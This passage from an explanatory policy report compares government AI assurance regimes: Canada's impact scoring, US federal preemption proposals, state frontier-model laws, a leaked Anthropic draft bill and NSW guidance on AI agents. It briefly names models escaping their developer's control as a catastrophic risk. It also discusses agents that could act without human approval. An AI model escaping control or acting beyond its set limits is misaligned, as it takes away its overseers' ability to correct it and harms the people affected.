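NSW has one central register, while each federal agency keeps its own, so a central official who wanted a complete federal list would have to collect them all. However, the federal policy makes someone answerable for each use, whereas the accountable official in a large NSW agency may oversee dozens of systems and know little about any one of them.

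It is too early to know which works better. The first of the new federal requirements took effect on 15 June 2026, and the Digital Transformation Agency set the rest to start in December 2026.

### How Canada turns answers into a score

The national framework describes NSW as the first government in the world to make an AI assurance framework compulsory. That depends on whether Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making counts as one. The directive already covered federal systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, but it applies to automated decision systems whether or not they use AI.

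The directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes these as any decisions that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive can apply even if the computer does only part of the analysis, so a calculation like Robodebt's would probably need an assessment.

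Departments complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the points for its 65 risk questions:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** |

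Another 41 questions cover consultation and safeguards, for up to 77 points. A department gets 15% off its risk score if it earns at least 62 of these points (80%), and no reduction otherwise.

Suppose the application chatbot belonged to a federal department and scored 90 risk points. That is 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III, the second-highest level. With 62 points for safeguards, the calculation becomes:

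90 × 0.85 = 76.5, and 76.5 ÷ 169 ≈ 45%

The chatbot drops to Level II. With 61 points it would have stayed in Level III, so one more safeguard near the threshold can change a system's level. A department that already has 62 points does not improve its score by adding more safeguards.

The discount can change the level only for systems that score a little above a boundary. A system with a risk score of roughly 51% to 59% can fall from Level III to Level II, and one with a score of roughly 76% to 88% can fall from Level IV to Level III. A system that scores 95% stays in Level IV whatever safeguards it has. This is a reasonable compromise between inherent and residual risk, because it rewards careful teams without letting an optimistic team get a low level for a very dangerous system.

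One weakness of the scoring is that questions about data carry about a third of the points, slightly more than questions about the system's impact on people. A system with the worst possible answers on both impact and the type of decision would have 60 points, or 36%, and would need about 26 more from the other areas to reach Level III. Most harmful systems would score points elsewhere, but one that used little personal data could end up with a surprisingly low level. The NSW tool has rules meant to prevent this, which make certain uses high-risk whatever the total.

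Second, the Government of Canada tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. This is cautious for safeguards, since an unknown safeguard earns no points, but it can understate risks. A team that hasn't found out whether its chatbot could harm disabled applicants gets a lower risk score than a team that knows it could. Queensland's short form treats "maybe" as a yes, which is a much better rule. However, Canadian departments must repeat the assessment before the system goes into use, when they should know more.

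### What each Canadian level requires

The impact level decides how much outside review a system needs:

| Level | Score | Expected impact | Outside review or approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | No compulsory peer review |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Peer review by at least one expert |
| III | 51–75% | High | Peer review by at least one expert |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Peer review, and specific authority from the Treasury Board |

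The peer review rules come from guidance by the Government of Canada (2025), and the rule on Treasury Board authority comes from the government's draft guide, *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?* The Treasury Board is a committee of the federal cabinet, so a Level IV system needs a decision by ministers. This is a stronger check than an NSW agency faces for a critical use, because the NSW review committee can only advise.

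Peer review may have limited independence because the department that wants the system also selects the reviewers. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lists academics, officials from other governments, people from civil society groups and outside companies as possible reviewers. A department could choose a demanding critic or someone who hopes to get more work from it. NSW avoids this problem by sending every referral to the same committee.

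The required human involvement also varies with the level. At every level, departments must consult their lawyers before developing or buying a system, test it, monitor its results and give people a way to challenge decisions. The extra duties can be light. One published federal assessment lists no requirement for staff training, a continuity plan or approval to operate, but the department must still explain in plain language how the system contributes to decisions.

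Publishing the assessments is probably the most valuable part of the Canadian system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to release the final assessment before a system goes into production, and to update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. This lets an applicant read what the department believed about a chatbot's risks. California and Texas keep comparable assessments confidential.

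### Why the directive stops at federal departments

A Treasury Board directive is an instruction from the federal cabinet to its own organisations. Provincial ministries answer to provincial cabinets, so the Treasury Board has no authority over an Ontario benefits office, for example.

The federal questionnaire has an open licence, so provinces are free to copy it, but Ontario, Québec and Prince Edward Island have each written their own requirements. Ontario's directive, like the federal approach, bases a system's safeguards on its risk level. This idea is common, so the similarity doesn't show that Ontario took it from the federal government.

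A province that adopted the questionnaire would save some design work and could compare its systems with published federal ones. It would still have to decide who approves a high-risk system, because a score doesn't determine that. It should probably also change the rule on unknown answers.

### The US executive order of December 2025

The US debate is about preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress has tried and failed at least twice to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on such enforcement from a bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

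President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In Section 8, he told his advisers to draft a law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws, but not to propose preempting laws on "State government procurement and use of AI". Connecticut's impact assessments and California's purchasing rules fall under that exception.

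People could easily read this exception too broadly, because it applies only to the draft law. Three other parts of the order have no such exception:

- Section 3 creates a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.
- Section 4 tells the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- Section 5 makes states with laws on that list ineligible for some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows. It also tells agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.

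A lawsuit over how Connecticut chooses its own software still seems unlikely. The order objects mainly to burdens on AI companies, and US courts have generally given states more freedom as buyers than as regulators. But the order also criticises a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" on the grounds that it may force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. A federal official who accepted that argument could make the same complaint about Connecticut's similar ban on launching systems with a disparate impact.

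### What Washington has proposed since

The president's advisers delivered their recommendations in March 2026. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress not to override a state's rules for the AI it buys or uses itself, and gives policing and public schools as examples. This is more specific than the executive order and would clearly protect a rule on police facial recognition, but it has no legal effect unless Congress acts on it.

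Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have since put forward two different texts. Section 121 of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from June, would stop states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It has no separate exception for government purchasing, but it would not affect state laws on what happens after a model is deployed, including its use.

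That would protect most state assessment rules, since agencies usually buy models that companies have already released. The protection is less clear when an agency trains a model itself. The draft counts fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as something a developer does. If a state law required agencies to check the training data for a chatbot they were fine-tuning, someone could argue that the law regulated development. It would be odd for Congress to stop a state from supervising its own programmers, and the sponsors probably did not intend that, but a short exception would remove the doubt.

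The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would prevent states from placing new duties on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, and incident reports. Under section 9, this would not affect state laws on "the procurement or use of AI systems by State governments". The bill was introduced on 23 July and was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

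Most state assessments would be safe even without this exception. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack. A chatbot that wrongly turns away applicants falls far below that threshold. The exception matters more for contracts, because it would apparently let a state require a developer to share its safety tests as a condition of the contract.

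The wording also leaves a small gap, because it mentions use by "State governments", not cities or counties. A city could still rely on a broader exception for laws on the use of AI, as long as its law placed no duties on developers over how they build, test or release models.

| Text | Status | State laws it targets | States' own purchasing and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Signed | Those that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy | Exempt from the proposed law, but not expressly from lawsuits or funding conditions |
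| White House framework, March 2026 | Recommendation to Congress | Those that impose "undue burdens" | Exempt |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Discussion draft | Those specifically on model development | No separate exemption, but laws on use survive |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bill in committee in September | New duties on developers over catastrophic risks | Exempt |

Senators are drafting their own bill that would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If it advances, states should check whether it has an exception like the one in the FRONTIER Act, because a broadly worded ban on state AI laws could accidentally cover states' rules for their own agencies.

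### One national rule or many

Supporters of a national rule argue that 50 sets of requirements are expensive to follow, especially for start-ups, and that some state laws effectively regulate companies outside the state. In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan added the safety argument that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines" because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50. State leaders answer that preemption would stop them from dealing with AI's worst effects, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

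These arguments are mostly about companies, and the case for uniformity is weaker when a state regulates its own agencies. Connecticut's rules for its agencies don't apply to a hospital in Ohio, and a supplier that dislikes them can sell to someone else. States also answer to their own voters for how they run the police and decide benefit claims.

Variation also lets governments learn from each other's mistakes. If Australia had made the 2022 NSW framework binding on every state, they might all still be letting agencies avoid outside review by rating their own safeguards generously. NSW has since changed its method twice. National governments are not necessarily better at checking their own systems, since Robodebt was a federal scheme.

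But variation wastes a lot of effort on testing. Suppose it takes 50 hours to check 300 of a chatbot's answers. If Australia's six states and two mainland territories each ran the same test on the same product, they would spend 400 hours on work that one of them could do in 50. Each government would still need to test its own version, because eligibility rules and applicants differ. It is probably best to share tests of the basic product and let each state decide whether to use it, and for what.

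### What governments share in practice

Templates are the easiest thing for governments to copy from each other, as the copies of the first NSW framework show. But a government that copies a template can inherit a weakness that the original author later fixes. Western Australia, for example, began with the residual ratings that NSW has since abandoned.

Definitions of AI also spread, though less evenly. The national framework suggests that staff treat a product as AI if its supplier or the public does, and Queensland's assessment, released three months later, uses almost the same test. NSW had its own definition, so a product could count as AI in one state but not the other.

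Governments share much less about what their reviews find. The Australian Government promised that governments would share what they learned and use it in later versions of the framework, but the review boards in NSW and Western Australia keep most of their advice private. Experts carry some knowledge from one government to another. Ian Oppermann, who was to chair the first NSW committee, later joined Western Australia's board. Canadian departments can ask provincial or municipal experts to review a federal system. Canada's published assessments are the clearest example of routine sharing, because any province can read them without asking.

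Governments seem to share incident reports least. Australia's new federal policy requires each agency to have a process for incidents, but the Digital Transformation Agency doesn't mention passing the reports on to the states. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive audit reports on the largest AI developers, but those would contain little about a benefits chatbot. If a supplier's chatbot told eligible people in Queensland that they didn't qualify, an agency in NSW using the same product might first hear about it from a journalist.

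## What frontier-model laws add to a state's own checks

When an agency assesses an AI system, it mostly looks at how the system will be used. Officials record what the system is for, whom it affects, what data it handles and whether staff can step in. They usually learn much less about the underlying model, the general-purpose software that produces the answers. In Canada's federal questionnaire, for example, questions about the algorithm account for less than a tenth of the risk points.

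California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to assess and describe their models, whoever uses them. An agency could in principle combine what it knows about how it uses a model with what the developer knows about the model itself. But these laws address catastrophes, and most of the harm that a benefits office or a police force can do with AI is smaller and more ordinary.

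### Two chatbots in the same tier

Suppose two NSW agencies build the application chatbot on different models. The purpose, applicants, personal data and staffed telephone line are the same, so the state's tool would put both chatbots in the high tier. But one chatbot might make up answers much more often than the other. In 2026 tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models, leading models guessed between 4% and 59% of the time when they didn't know an answer, depending on the model.

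These percentages cover only the questions a model can't answer, so they are not overall error rates. A model that guesses on 59% of those questions but knows the answer to 98% of everything applicants ask would get about 1.2% of all questions wrong. One that guesses on only 4% but knows just 60% of the answers would get 1.6% wrong, and would leave far more applicants without an answer. Either chatbot might also improve if the agency made it answer from the official rules. To find out which is safer, the agency has to test the finished chatbots on realistic questions.

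A high tier in NSW leads to extra reviews but doesn't guarantee such a test. Governments have a better chance to measure accuracy when vendors compete for a contract, although Ontario's experience with AI scribes shows how easily a government can waste that chance.

If the supplier switches to another model after the test, the results no longer apply, but the tier probably won't change. An official who repeated the assessment might well give the same answers, because the chatbot would still have the same purpose and users.

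### What the three laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), it requires certain developers to publish a framework describing how they govern and reduce risks, disclose more about how they define and assess catastrophic risk, and report some safety incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law also requires them to publish transparency reports and extends whistleblower protections.

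New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced the text passed in 2025. The legislature had done much the same with the LOADinG Act, but this time it kept the main duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. In its transparency report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and explain how far outside evaluators took part.

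Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same template but adds an annual audit by an independent third party, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, apparently from 2028 |
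| Transparency reports on models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |

The New York and California deadlines come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Illinois one from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The later date for Illinois frameworks is less certain than the one for audits. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) appears to include both among the duties that take effect later, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) mentions only the audit.

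The audits apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company required to hire an auditor, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A public finding that the company broke its own safety rules might cost it more, especially if it sells to governments.

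### What an agency could learn from the disclosures

The frameworks should help a state that plans to rely on a model for years find out how the developer protects it from theft, who inside the company can stop a release, and whether outsiders have examined the model. Agencies outside the three states can read the frameworks too, so an Ontario ministry or an NSW hospital could benefit from California's law without a similar law at home.

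The disclosures are much less useful for deciding whether the application chatbot gives good advice. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach", with no set standards for what developers disclose. The disclosures concern catastrophic risk, and the threshold for damage is $1 billion, as in the FRONTIER Act. A chatbot that wrongly told people they did not qualify for a $5,000 benefit would have to mislead 200,000 of them to cause $1 billion in losses. Even those losses would probably not count, because they would come from thousands of separate conversations.

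A developer can therefore comply without publishing how often its model gets eligibility rules wrong, or whether it gives worse answers to people who are new to English. Similarly, a model that police use to summarise witness statements could be less accurate for some groups, and contribute to a wrongful arrest, without coming near the threshold. Many developers publish accuracy results voluntarily, but they choose the tests, and few of those tests resemble the work of a benefits office.

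Frontier-model laws also don't cover most of the systems that have caused problems so far. None of the six systems that California's 2025 inventory lists as in use appears to be a frontier model, and Poppy, which does run on frontier models, is not on the inventory. So SB 53 and the inventory law rarely cover the same system.

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, also allows developers to redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cyber security, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the redaction, justify it as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Keeping the full text helps a buyer, who can ask to read it under a confidentiality agreement. The developer could refuse, but it could not plausibly claim that the document no longer existed.

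Incident reports are also limited because they go to emergency managers and regulators. If a developer discovers a critical safety incident on 1 March involving the model behind a state's chatbot, Illinois officials should hear by 4 March, but California's might not hear until 16 March. The benefits office that runs the chatbot may have to wait for officials in one of those states, or the supplier, to pass on the news. Wrong advice from the chatbot would almost certainly not count as a critical safety incident.

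From 2028, Illinois will have independent auditors check developers' claims. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a shift from transparency to verification. Independent checking addresses the weakness that Ontario's auditor found in the scribe purchase, where officials accepted signed declarations. But the auditors will check compliance with the law, so a company could pass by keeping its promises about catastrophic risk even if the chatbot misreads the benefit rules.

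### Linking the laws to purchasing rules

SB 53 doesn't seem to make this link. The summary in *California SB 53*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists duties for developers and for the Office of Emergency Services but none for agencies that buy models. California would be a good place to start, since its agencies already have to assess the risk of every generative AI purchase. The purchasing form could require the supplier to name the exact model and attach its transparency report, which would take a few minutes.

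LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises an Illinois rule that requires developers to publish a report before they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report would help an agency track model changes, but it would not replace the tests that a buyer should demand. It also shows only that a new model exists. A small company that sells the agency a chatbot might switch to the new model the same day or a year later, so the agency needs notice of the change from its own supplier. The contract could require this notice, along with notice of critical safety incidents.

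Illinois cities may have less freedom to write such terms because, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, SB 315 bans local regulation of AI. A city could reasonably argue that it sets conditions for its own purchases as a customer, not a regulator, but its lawyers would want to check the ban's wording first.

In an interview for its *AI for public servants*, Digital NSW promised to add more guidance on procurement to the state's framework later, as one of several new modules.

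### The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress

Congress may override the three laws before Illinois's first audit. Federal proposals followed the president's 2025 executive order, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has added its own. In June 2026 the company urged Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). On 16 October, Politico published the confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers.

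Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Evaluators would register with the federal Commerce Department and check developers' models. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk above California's threshold for a catastrophe. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

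Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws that would fall. The FRONTIER Act would treat them in much the same way. He considers Anthropic's draft weaker for other reasons:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no federal standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.
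- The court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that it would have no matching instruction to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.
- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

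Hashim also considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape control and AI that automates AI research. The objection to self-certified evaluators seems the most serious for a government buyer, because an evaluation is useful evidence in a purchase only if the evaluator was competent and free to fail the product.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the reply. Cimino wrote that preemption should be narrow, and that the new text would make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended court approval as a guard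 against abuse but accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He added that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to revisit them.

Mowshowitz argued that the draft fell well short of the very strong federal standard that Anthropic had set as its condition for overriding state laws. He also argued that in an emergency the government should be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards. The first criticism is hard to answer while evaluators need no licence. The strength of the second depends more on how much one trusts the government with that power.

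Most of the states' checks on their own agencies would probably survive the draft, because they concern how an agency uses AI. But Stanciuc reports that under the draft, no agency or official other than the Commerce Department, acting through the court, could suspend a model. That provision surely isn't meant to stop a benefits office from turning off its own chatbot. But if a governor told every state agency to stop using a model after an incident, as Québec did in 2025 with a whole class of virtual assistants, the developer might argue that the order was a suspension. Adding a sentence to the draft to protect states' decisions as customers would settle the matter.

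### The NSW guide to AI agents

The model's behaviour matters more when software can act. An AI agent plans and carries out tasks towards a goal, while a basic chatbot only produces text. If the application chatbot became an agent, it might look up a person's records, ask for missing documents and submit the claim, so an error could change someone's file.

NSW published Australia's first government guidelines on agents in October 2025. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) is not mandatory, and it has no fixed list of actions that need human approval. The agent's owner, a named official, decides what the agent may do alone, what a person must approve and what only people may do. The agent must not be able to change these limits. For the benefits agent, a sensible owner might let it check for missing pages, require approval before it alters a record, and leave every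 refusal to an official.

Under the guide, pilots should start with little autonomy and a person involved, and a senior official should approve the move to full production. The advice is looser after that, and a table comparing types of automation lists approval checkpoints for autonomous agents as "optional", with the owner watching for anomalies. An agency could follow the guide and still let an agent refuse claims on its own, unless another rule prevented it.

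Agencies will be tempted to do so because approval takes a lot of staff time. If the agent handles 500 claims a day and an official needs three minutes to check each one, the checks take 25 hours, which is more than three people can do in an eight-hour day. Officials with less time will either check a sample or approve claims without reading them properly.

The advice on records is stronger. Owners should track the agent's activity, the tools it uses, changes to its memory and its costs, and be able to export the timestamped inputs, actions and outputs behind a decision. From this log, an official hearing an appeal could see if the agent had opened the wrong person's record, which would be very hard to work out from the refusal letter.

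The guide also comes closer to assessing the model than most of the state's other checks. Agencies should record why they chose a model, use an already approved one if possible, test both the model and the agent, and watch for changes to either. An agent's behaviour may change even if the supplier alters nothing, because the agent can store new facts and strategies as it works. Several agents working together can repeat one agent's mistake, so a second agent is a poor substitute for an independent check.

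Each owner should have no more than three to five agents by default. In Digital NSW's *AI for public servants* interview on agents, Daniel Roelink advised agencies to tie each agent to a role, so that someone takes it over when the owner leaves.

Although the guide is optional, programmes that use agents must go through the state's ordinary assessment, the AI Assessment Framework, and high-risk ones must go to the AI Review Committee, according to the NSW Government's *NSW leading the way on safe AI use* (2025). Using an agent doesn't by itself send a programme to the committee. An agent that logs IT faults could stay in a low tier, while the benefits agent would almost certainly be rated high-risk.

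The timing of the assessment is a weak point. Digital NSW notes that staff can technically deploy an agent in minutes, but it doesn't mention the assessment in its checklist for pilots. In its checklist for full production, it tells teams to update the assessment, which assumes they have already done one. A team that worked only from the pilot checklist could try an agent on real applicants before anyone had rated its risk.
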